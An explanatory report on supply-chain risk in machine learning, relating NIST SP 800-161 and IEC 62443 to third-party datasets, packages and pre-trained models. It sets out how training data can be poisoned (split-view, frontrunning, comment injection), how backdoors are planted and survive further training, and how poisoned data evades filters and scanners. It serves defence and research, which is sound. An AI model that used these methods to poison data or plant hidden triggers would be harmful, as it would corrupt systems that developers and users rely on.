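# Supply-chain risk from third-party datasets and software libraries in machine learning, and how NIST SP 800-161 and IEC 62443 address it

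## What machine learning systems take from outside, and the two sets of guidance

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most organisations that build machine learning systems download datasets that other people collected, install free software libraries, and often start from a model that somebody else has already trained. A system's supply chain is everyone and everything that supplies a component of it, including the suppliers' own suppliers. A third-party component is a dataset, software package, model or service from outside the organisation that uses it. The risk is that one of these components contains a flaw, either accidental or planted by an attacker, and that the finished system inherits it.

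NIST SP 800-161 is a US government publication on supply-chain risk, and IEC 62443 is an international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Both are established guidance relevant to the problem, but neither was written for machine learning.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) lists six components of the machine learning supply chain: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published this guidance alone in October 2025. Seven partner agencies, from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, endorsed the expanded version, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which keeps the same six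 components. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, uses four categories in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025): data, infrastructure, models and applications. The directorate considers most risks to infrastructure and hardware similar to those of conventional computer systems. The discussion below focuses mainly on data, software and models, which can combine the two because a model file holds numbers learned from data and may also contain program code.

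### From data collection to deployment

This report uses an invented example throughout, in which a water utility buys a pump-fault detector from a vendor. The detector uses vibration data from sensors on the pumps to flag those that are likely to fail. To build it, the vendor started from a downloaded model and trained it on a public vibration dataset and recordings from the utility's own plant. The vendor also installed about 60 Python packages, eight of which its developers chose. The application is realistic. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), a plan for AI security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes predictive maintenance from sensor data among its use cases.

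The vendor first needs recordings of healthy and failing pumps, each labeled with the pump's condition. The public dataset contains other people's measurements and labels, and reflects their decisions about what to throw out. In a 2022 paper, ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, called data a critical component of the machine learning supply chain. It advised users to find out where inherited data came from, how people collected and transformed it, and whether an attacker could have reached any of it along the way.

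Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Someone could poison the detector by relabelling recordings of worn bearings as healthy before the vendor downloaded the dataset. How often this happens is hard to establish. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate cited research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, but it later replaced the percentage with "several organisations". Laboratory experiments on how much tampering it takes to change a model are firmer evidence than surveys of this kind.

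The next step is training, in which a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers fit the labels. To save computing time, the vendor started from a pre-trained model it found on a model hub, a public site for sharing models and datasets, such as Hugging Face. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, expects in its report *SAFE-AI* that most organisations will acquire large language models from others because training is so expensive, and that they will have little or no means of judging the risks. The detector is a far smaller model, but the vendor is in the same position because it did not see how the original model was trained.

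A model of this sort may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return whatever label the attacker picked. For the detector, the trigger might be a short artificial pattern in the vibration signal that makes a failing pump look healthy, and the attacker would have to get that pattern into the signal. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the research literature that require control of both the training data and the input at the time of use. A backdoor is therefore less useful against sensors on a closed plant network than against a chatbot that takes text from anybody. In ordinary software, "backdoor" has an older meaning, hidden access for an attacker, which doesn't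 require a trigger in the sensor data.

Training also needs software, and most of it comes as packages. A package is a published, installable unit of software, such as a Python library. Developers download packages from a public service called a package registry; Python's is PyPI. The vendor's developers asked for eight packages. The installer fetched about 52 more, most of which the developers may never have heard of, because the eight need other packages, and some of those need others in turn. A package installed only because another package needs it is called a transitive dependency.

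Any of the 60 packages can pose a risk, because a Python package normally runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it. A malicious one could copy the vendor's files or interfere with training. NIST includes third-party libraries in the source code that an attacker might modify, and notes that control of source code is another route to a backdoor, particularly where an organisation outsources its training. The Australian Signals Directorate cites a 2024 case in which people who installed a compromised AI library also unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware, and LiteLLM, a Python library, was central to two compromises in 2026.

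After training, the vendor bundles the saved weights with the packages and the code that reads the sensors. Anyone who receives the bundle, or any part of it, can use two basic checks, a hash and a signature. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity approved the file. Both can reveal a change made after publication, but if the vibration dataset was already poisoned when its curators computed the hash, the vendor's copy will still match.

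Deployment adds the remaining components. The utility may run the detector on its own server, with a graphics processor whose drivers and firmware come from more suppliers, or the vendor may run it in a rented cloud. New data also keeps coming in after deployment, since the vendor will probably retrain the detector on new recordings as pumps age or the utility replaces them. NSA (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies, divides the life of an AI system into six stages, from planning to monitoring. The agencies list the data supply chain as a risk at every stage, and maliciously modified data at every stage after planning.

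### How a trained model differs from ordinary software

Much of this would be familiar to anyone who has managed software suppliers. Two things would not.

The detector's source code does not show how the detector will behave. The code loads a recording, does arithmetic on it using the model's weights, and prints a result. With different weights, the same code becomes a different detector, perhaps one that ignores worn bearings. ODNI contrasts this with traditional programming, where it says the code explains all outcomes. That slightly overstates how much traditional code explains, but the contrast is broadly right. The NSA and its partners warn that because a model learns its decision rules from the training data, anyone able to tamper with that data can change how the system decides. Code review, the usual way to look for sabotage in software, does not examine these learned rules. Testing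 can reveal some tampering. A tester who feeds the detector ordinary recordings will notice if it has become generally worse, but will not notice a backdoor whose trigger is absent from those recordings.

The other difference is that a flaw in the data stays in the weights after somebody deletes the data. The arithmetic of training shows why. In the simplest form of training, the program takes one example at a time and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that example:

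*w*ₜ = *w*ₜ₋₁ − η*g*ₜ

Here *w*ₜ stands for the weights after step *t*, *g*ₜ for the gradient (the direction in which the error on that step's example grows fastest), and η for a small step size. After *T* steps the weights are

*w*ₜ₌T = *w*₀ − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*T)

If the third example was poisoned, deleting the recording from the vendor's disk does not change the sum, which already contains *g*₃. The vendor also cannot remove its effect by recalculating *g*₃ and adding it back, because the program computed *g*₄ and everything after it from weights that *g*₃ had already changed. The downloaded model is *w*₀ in the same formula, and is itself the result of a sum over examples that the vendor has never seen.

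A vendor can replace a faulty package with a sound version, but this doesn't undo any damage the bad code did while it ran. The sure way to remove the effects of bad data is to retrain without it, starting from a model that was never trained on it. Researchers are also working on machine unlearning, which NIST defines as selectively removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Some approximate methods may avoid retraining from scratch, but they still require someone to know which examples to remove.

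Privacy attacks are further evidence that models retain traces of their training data. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker can sometimes recover training content from a model that no longer has access to the original dataset. The NSA and its partners point out that inaccurate data can compromise the models trained on it and then any models built on them. The vendor of the pump detector could therefore clean its own dataset thoroughly and still pass on a fault from the model it downloaded.

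### SP 800-161 and IEC 62443

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the current revision of NIST SP 800-161, which NIST publishes free of charge. It advises organisations on how to identify, assess and reduce the security risks that reach them through suppliers, which it calls cybersecurity supply chain risk management, or C-SCRM. The first version dates from 2015. According to NIST, the 2022 revision was part of the response to a 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity. NIST issued corrections and clarifications in November 2024. It wrote the guidance under a law that makes it responsible for security guidelines for US federal agencies, but anybody else may use it voluntarily. The guidance covers information technology, operational technology (computers that monitor or control physical equipment) and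 connected devices. Boyens and colleagues did not have machine learning in mind, but the problem they start from also applies to it. Buyers often cannot see how their suppliers develop a product, and Boyens and colleagues show that visibility and control shrink with each further tier of suppliers. The water utility has a contract with its vendor, but the vendor very likely has none with the people who recorded the vibration dataset or who maintain the 60 packages.

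IEC 62443 is a series of standards developed jointly by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation (ISA). ISA set up the responsible committee in 2002 and sells the standards part by part. They cover industrial control systems, the computers, networks and devices that run physical processes, which the standards call "industrial automation and control systems". They are intended for asset owners such as the water utility, makers of automation products, integrators who build and maintain the systems, and companies that supply services to them. In *Status of the 62443 Standards*, a post for ISAGCA, the alliance that promotes the series, committee co-chair Eric Cosman argues that general information security standards apply to control systems only to some degree, because the systems must stay available and operate safely. A failure can hurt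 people, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* addresses that danger for AI in particular. The first part of IEC 62443 appeared in 2007 and was also not written for machine learning. According to the IEC, the technical requirements for components cover embedded devices, network components, host components and software applications. The detector as a whole could count as a software application, but the dataset behind it fits none of these categories.

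ODNI and NIST have taken different views on whether guidance of this general kind can cope with machine learning. ODNI thought in 2022 that existing supply-chain frameworks were adequate and that organisations only had to apply them differently. Its five-page paper states this position but does not test it by going through any framework control by control. NIST leaned the other way in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. In a passage quoted by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), it wrote that AI systems bring risks "not comprehensively addressed by current risk frameworks and approaches". NIST has since begun to write separate guidance for AI. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, covers a January 2026 meeting about one such draft, where NIST also gave an update on its control overlays for AI systems. These overlays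 select and adapt controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, on which SP 800-161 also builds, so the two positions may turn out to be closer in practice than they sound.

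## How tampered data gets into training datasets

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and measured the resulting harm. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker would get the altered examples into a dataset. It identifies two ways to do this with datasets collected from the web, neither of which requires breaking into a computer. It assumes an attacker with little money, little skill and no inside knowledge.

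### Split-view poisoning

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the original websites. Maintainers publish addresses instead of files because of copyright, privacy and the size of the files. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images, which would fill several hundred terabytes.

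Each entry in the list is a pair (*u*, *c*), where *u* is the address and *c* the caption. Suppose the maintainer collected the image at time *t*, and a user downloads it at a later time *t*′. If *x*(*t*) stands for what the website returns at time *t*, the user is trusting that

*x*(*t*′) = *x*(*t*)

Some datasets are published as a list of web addresses and labels, and users download the content themselves. The list does not guarantee that they get the content the maintainer saw, because whoever controls a website can change it after the list is published. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

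The simplest way to take control of a website is to buy its domain name after the owner stops paying for it. The new owner can then serve a different image to anyone who later downloads the dataset, while earlier copies stay clean. The attacker cannot change the captions but can use them to choose which images to replace. To make a model mistake a certain picture for an apple, the attacker finds cheap expired domains whose images have "apple" in the caption and serves that picture at those addresses. In a simulation on a local copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, this worked for 60% of the chosen pictures, with 1,000 replaced images for each.

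Carlini and colleagues priced the attack on ten datasets. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought domains hosting between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each one. For $60, the attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar collection, which comes to roughly 40,000 or 75,000 images. A revised version of the paper also lists slightly lower minimum figures, some of which appear here:

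| Dataset | Year | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because collecting the images had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in that time.

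Old datasets are worth attacking only if people still download them. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each one with a "not found" error instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Dataset maintainers can defend against this attack by publishing a hash of each image, so that the user's download program can discard any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack completely, but it also discards harmless images, because resizing or recompressing a photograph changes its hash. CC-3M originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them probably harmless. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate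 small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches one.

The makers of six of the ten datasets adopted Carlini and colleagues' integrity checks. Two others, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. The makers of LAION-400M left the check optional. According to the researchers, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

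The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity protection. The researchers agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. The reviewers had a point about novelty, but the missing protection matters more to someone downloading one of these datasets.

### Frontrunning poisoning

Wikipedia forbids automated crawling of its live pages but publishes a snapshot, or copy of the whole encyclopedia, twice a month. Developers of language models train on these snapshots. Anyone can edit an article, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time will rarely be in place when the copying program reaches the page. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker who knows when the program will reach a page can edit it just beforehand. The altered text then stays in the snapshot even if moderators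 revert the edit ten minutes later.

Let *t* now be the time at which the program copies the article, *s* the time of the malicious edit, and Δ the time moderators take to undo it. The edit gets into the snapshot if

*s* ≤ *t* < *s* + Δ

Users of a snapshot trust that moderators have had a chance to correct it, but moderators have not had that chance for edits made in this window. Checking the snapshot's hash does not reveal these edits, because every user receives exactly the file that Wikipedia published.

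Predicting *t* turns out to be easy. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the start time of each snapshot, and several programs then work through the articles in numerical order at a nearly steady pace. The attacker can therefore estimate

*t* ≈ *T* + (*t*ₚ − *T*ₚ)

where *T* is the start of the current snapshot, *T*ₚ the start of the previous one, and *t*ₚ the time at which the previous one reached the same article. If that took nine hours last time, it will take about nine hours again. Wikipedia doesn't publish *t*ₚ, but Carlini and colleagues worked it out by checking which edits had made it into the snapshot and which had come too late. Most of their predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

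The attacker still has to choose a moment. Moderators may catch an early edit, and a late one misses the snapshot. For *N* articles, the researchers estimated the share of malicious edits that would get through as

share = (1/*N*) Σ *b*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)

Here *b*ᵢ is 1 if the edit to article *i* comes before the earliest time the program could have copied the article, and 0 otherwise. The term *r*ᵢ is the probability that somebody reverts the edit before the latest such time. The researchers took this probability from 18 months of edit history and made no edits themselves. With the best choice of timing, the share was 6.5% for English Wikipedia. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, with a share of up to 25.3%.

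The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit to a typical Wikipedia article succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia that somebody could rewrite. Editing limits and bans would stop an attacker long before they rewrote that much, but an attacker who targets one article can try again if an edit fails.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that attackers can't predict when a given article will be copied. Spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from a randomly timed edit, assuming vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect. Wikipedia could also delay releasing each snapshot and apply trusted moderators' corrections in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure works against an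 edit subtle enough for moderators to accept.

### Hosted, purchased and model-generated data

The vibration recordings in the pump example could be stored as a few files on a model hub, which would avoid the risk of expired domains. The vendor would then depend on whoever controls the account that uploaded them. An attacker could take over the account and replace the recordings, or publish a poisoned dataset under a plausible name. PromptRiskDB, a public copy of MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, lists the publishing of poisoned datasets as an attack and recommends keeping a detailed history of each dataset. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions, so the vendor can record which one it used and request the same one again. Like a hash, this protects only against changes made after the vendor records the version. Some datasets on hubs are only lists of links to images, and those images are still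 exposed to expired domains.

Organisations also pay outside companies to label data. A contracted annotator can't change the recordings but could label worn bearings as healthy. This is the reverse of split-view poisoning, in which the attacker controls the image but not its caption. The vendor can catch some of this mislabelling by having a second, unconnected annotator label a sample of the same recordings. A company that also makes the recordings is harder to check, because it can skew the detector without a single wrong label. If it supplies only healthy examples of one make of pump, the detector may learn to classify every pump of that make as healthy.

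The cost of this route is hard to estimate because it involves bribing or deceiving somebody, or planting a worker. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach to every data component of an AI system. This is realistic for annotators, because the vendor has a contract with them and can ask who does the work, but not for five billion web addresses whose owners have no contract with the vendor.

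Developers also train on text that another model has written or rewritten. A fault in that model can then enter the new dataset even if no outsider tampered with the files. The Australian Signals Directorate advises preferring real data to generated data, though because of bias, not sabotage. Rewriting can also remove poisoned text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* by having a model rewrite planted text before training. Rewriting removed the more artificial attacks, such as those meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of planted claims such as "this brand is better than that one" survived. The experiment gave the rewriting model poisoned text, so it does not show how much a poisoned model would pass on in its own writing.

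### Whether these routes are still open

Hash checks protect against split-view poisoning only if dataset publishers supply hashes and users check them. Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged, but it is off by default. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still came without hashes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that DataComp CommonPool, a follow-up to LAION-5B, is also a collection of web addresses.

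Frontrunning also seems to remain possible. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the 2023 paper came out, but *AI Data Security* (2025), from the NSA and its partners, still says the snapshots happen at known times. The agencies call both attacks viable threats to anyone who uses web-scale data. They took their figures from Carlini and colleagues, so they endorse the 2023 measurements but add no new ones.

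Graf and colleagues did make a new measurement, of a route that needs neither an expired domain nor good timing. Much of the training text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some of those pages let anyone post a comment. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled pages. When they put their own text in place of existing comments, 71.9% of it was still there after a standard program had extracted the text of the page. Of the pages that got this far, 5.5% passed the quality filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Multiplying these gives the chance that a comment attack on a random page reaches the training data:

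0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is 0.13% of pages, about twice the share of Dolma 3 that comes from Wikipedia (0.067%). In an earlier experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. To get that many into the dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The true number may be higher, because Graf and colleagues worked on stored copies to avoid harming real websites and so could not tell which sites block spam. They also ruled out online advertisements as a route, because the pages Common Crawl saves don't include the advert text.

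Hashes cannot stop poisoned comments, because there is no trusted earlier version to compare them with. The NSA guidance suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. It also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly, but few developers of large language models could follow that advice.

A PDF can also have a split view, showing one text to a human reader and giving another to the program that extracts text for a model. According to *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), many extraction programs and language-model services are vulnerable to this, and fairly lightweight defences reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Checking the file's hash doesn't detect the mismatch, because the file itself never changes.

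### Demonstrations and incidents

There is good evidence that these attacks are possible, but much weaker evidence that anyone has carried them out. Carlini and colleagues looked for past split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. In CC-3M they found one such domain, whose new owner answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. They searched only these two datasets, and some years ago, so later attacks could easily have gone unnoticed.

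Official statements have been more definite. The Australian Signals Directorate writes that joint reporting has "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". The linked reporting is the NSA guidance, which names no incident. For both web attacks, the guidance relies on Carlini and colleagues, who looked for real attacks and found none.

The directorate's other evidence was a survey figure of around 25%, which it later removed. The figure probably comes from a poll of 3,001 security managers in the US and the UK. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that 26% of them worked for organisations that had suffered data poisoning. The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey for ISMS.online, which sells compliance software. Even specialists find poisoning hard to detect, so it would be surprising if a quarter of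 organisations had correctly identified a case. Some respondents may have had other kinds of attack in mind.

INSS (2026), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists four prominent "real-world" cases, but two are research studies. One is the 2023 work on Wikipedia and LAION, in which nobody poisoned any data, and the other is a 2018 study involving doses of the drug warfarin. PromptRiskDB more accurately labels the 2023 work's split-view case an "exercise".

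The other two cases involve real manipulation. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours because hostile users had led it to post offensive messages (*Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025). They did this by talking to the chatbot, so no supplier's dataset was involved. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is more relevant here because crawlers can collect its articles as training text.

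Many chatbots now search the web as they answer, so one that repeats a planted falsehood may not have learned it from training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, training is unlikely to explain such a quick result, and the chatbots had probably found the page through a web search.

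Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, is openly trying to poison training data by getting AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted data. Futurism reports that, according to a source quoted by The Register, the project's members work for major US AI companies. It is unknown whether any of their data has reached a finished model.

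## How little tampered data changes a model, and how well it can be found

An attacker needs to get enough poisoned examples into a dataset to change the model. A backdoor can require very few, because the model has to learn only one association, between the trigger and the attacker's chosen response, and clean data does little to prevent it.

A stripped-down version of the pump detector shows why. Suppose it gives each recording a score

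*s* = *w*·*x* + *vt*

where *x* stands for the ordinary features of the recording and *w* for their weights. The term *t* is 1 if the attacker's pattern is present in the signal and 0 if it is absent, and *v* is the weight on that pattern. The detector converts *s* into a probability *p* that the pump is healthy. If the label *y* is 1 for healthy and 0 for failing, the usual training rule for such a model changes *v* after each example by

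Δ*v* = η(*y* − *p*)*t*

For a clean recording, *t* is 0, so *v* does not change, however many clean recordings the vendor adds. For a recording of a failing pump that carries the pattern and a false "healthy" label, *y* is 1 and *p* is close to 0, so *v* rises by almost the full step η. After enough of these examples, the pattern outweighs every sign of wear. A real neural network has no single weight for the trigger, and training on clean data disturbs the association somewhat.

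Testers are unlikely to find the trigger by chance. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary typically has at least 32,000 of them. With 32,000 tokens, a five-token trigger is one of about 3 × 10²² possible sequences. Benchmark scores don't reveal the trigger either, because the model performs normally on inputs without it.

### The 250-document result

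*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how many examples a backdoor needs. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an unrealistic amount of text. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and varied other conditions.

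The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. This made eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They poisoned the dataset in each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents, making 24 configurations, and trained each three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

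Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For *N* tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token *i* | earlier tokens))

An attack counted as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the point at which the text becomes visibly incoherent. The attack failed with 100 tampered documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200.

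The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The same 420,000 tokens are a very different share of each model's standard dataset:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

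The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made no visible difference to the attack.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to add a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. Packing many of them into the same training step made them less effective, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. One of the backdoored Pythia models scored within one percentage point of the clean model on all eight benchmarks.

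The pattern also held for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Here the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They then fitted a curve to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

where *n* is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. That is 3% of the first dataset and 0.034% of the second. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit equally well, so the curve is a summary of their data and not a law.

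When OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned through the company's public service, the language switch needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, again with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

### Whether a backdoor survives further training

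Gibberish is a fairly harmless result. After pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers also train a language model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests before they release it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive a realistic version of this later training, but they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. In a small simulation of safety training, 100 corrective examples cut the switch's success on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and a similar exercise on Pythia brought it almost to zero. However, the corrective examples were German questions with English answers, which directly contradict the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does could not choose examples so well.

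Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran a more realistic test with a far more harmful backdoor. They built agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and tried to make them run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens, then trained the models in three further stages without poisoned data: imitating good answers, learning which of two answers people prefer, and practising computer tasks for a reward.

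The backdoor survived all three stages. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, it worked on 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The researchers gave each prompt 32 tries and counted a success if any try worked, so the rate for a single try is lower. The backdoor worked less often in smaller models, reaching 51.9% of prompts at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion after the last stage. These figures are for a trigger made of ordinary text that might already be on the victim's machine. A rare string that the attacker has to plant worked on only 10.5% of prompts. On a standard set of prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models never ran the command.

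The 250-document figure is not a safe estimate for this kind of attack. The 92.7% result took about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried about 500,000 tokens, in 2,500 short documents that made up 0.0005% of the data, and the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. That was a single run with the weaker, planted trigger. Even a 1.4% rate could be useful to an attacker if thousands of people use the agent.

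Commercial models have many more than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small model sizes.

### Filtering the data

The obvious defence is to remove poisoned examples before training. How good the filter has to be depends on how many the attacker planted. If an attacker plants *N* documents and the filter catches a share *r* of them, *N*(1 − *r*) remain. In the gibberish experiment 100 documents were too few, so a filter facing 10,000 would need

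10,000 × (1 − *r*) ≤ 100

which means catching at least 99%.

Filters can work well against crudely poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger is an odd made-up word. One filter looks for unusually frequent words, and the other asks a language model to judge the examples. The researchers then tried both on their own poisoned data, which consisted of short answers to everyday questions. A model with a hidden preference, such as a fondness for Ronald Reagan, had written the answers, and the researchers had removed every answer that showed the preference.

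| Filter | Standard backdoor examples caught | Disguised examples caught | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 100% | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language-model judge | 100% | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% |

The filters found the disguised poison about as well as picking examples at random would. Telling the judge exactly how the attack worked raised its best result to only 5.8%. Models trained on the filtered data, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still learned the preference.

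Draganov and colleagues also had another model reword every answer. They describe the benefit as marginal, but in GPT-4.1 Mini, rewording cut the attack's success by half or more for three of the four preferences they tested. It didn't eliminate any of them. The main experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned. This represents a vendor who downloads a whole dataset from an attacker fairly well, but not a web crawl that includes a few bad pages.

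Developers often filter data for quality instead of security, which can increase the share of poisoned examples. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples, designed to pass such filters, with 1,900 clean ones. Discarding the lowest-rated half of the data removed none of the poisoned examples, so their share doubled from 5% to 10%. Discarding 90% left more than 90 poisoned examples among the remaining 200, or over 45%.

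False alarms do little harm when the data is web text, because a developer can discard a few percent of it and hardly notice. They are a bigger problem for the pump vendor, whose recordings of failing pumps are rare and look unusual. A filter that removes unusual recordings may discard the examples most important for training the detector.

### Inspecting the finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually has no training data to filter and can examine only the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft to check such models for backdoors. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

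The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner then collects the fragments that keep recurring and scores each fragment *x* by

*L*(*x*) = average over test prompts of [γ*L*(attention) + δ*L*(entropy) + ζ*L*(divergence)]

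A low score is suspicious. The attention term is low if the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the entropy term if the output becomes very predictable, and the divergence term if the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the terms. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any sharply changes the model's behaviour.

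Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that make a model produce a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that make a model write insecure code. Two other scanners did worse on the same models. On the Llama models, for example, they found 77% and 42% of the fixed-sentence backdoors, while Microsoft's found 83%.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be 0.8¹³, or about 5%. Anyone scanning thousands of models on a hub would want a much larger test.

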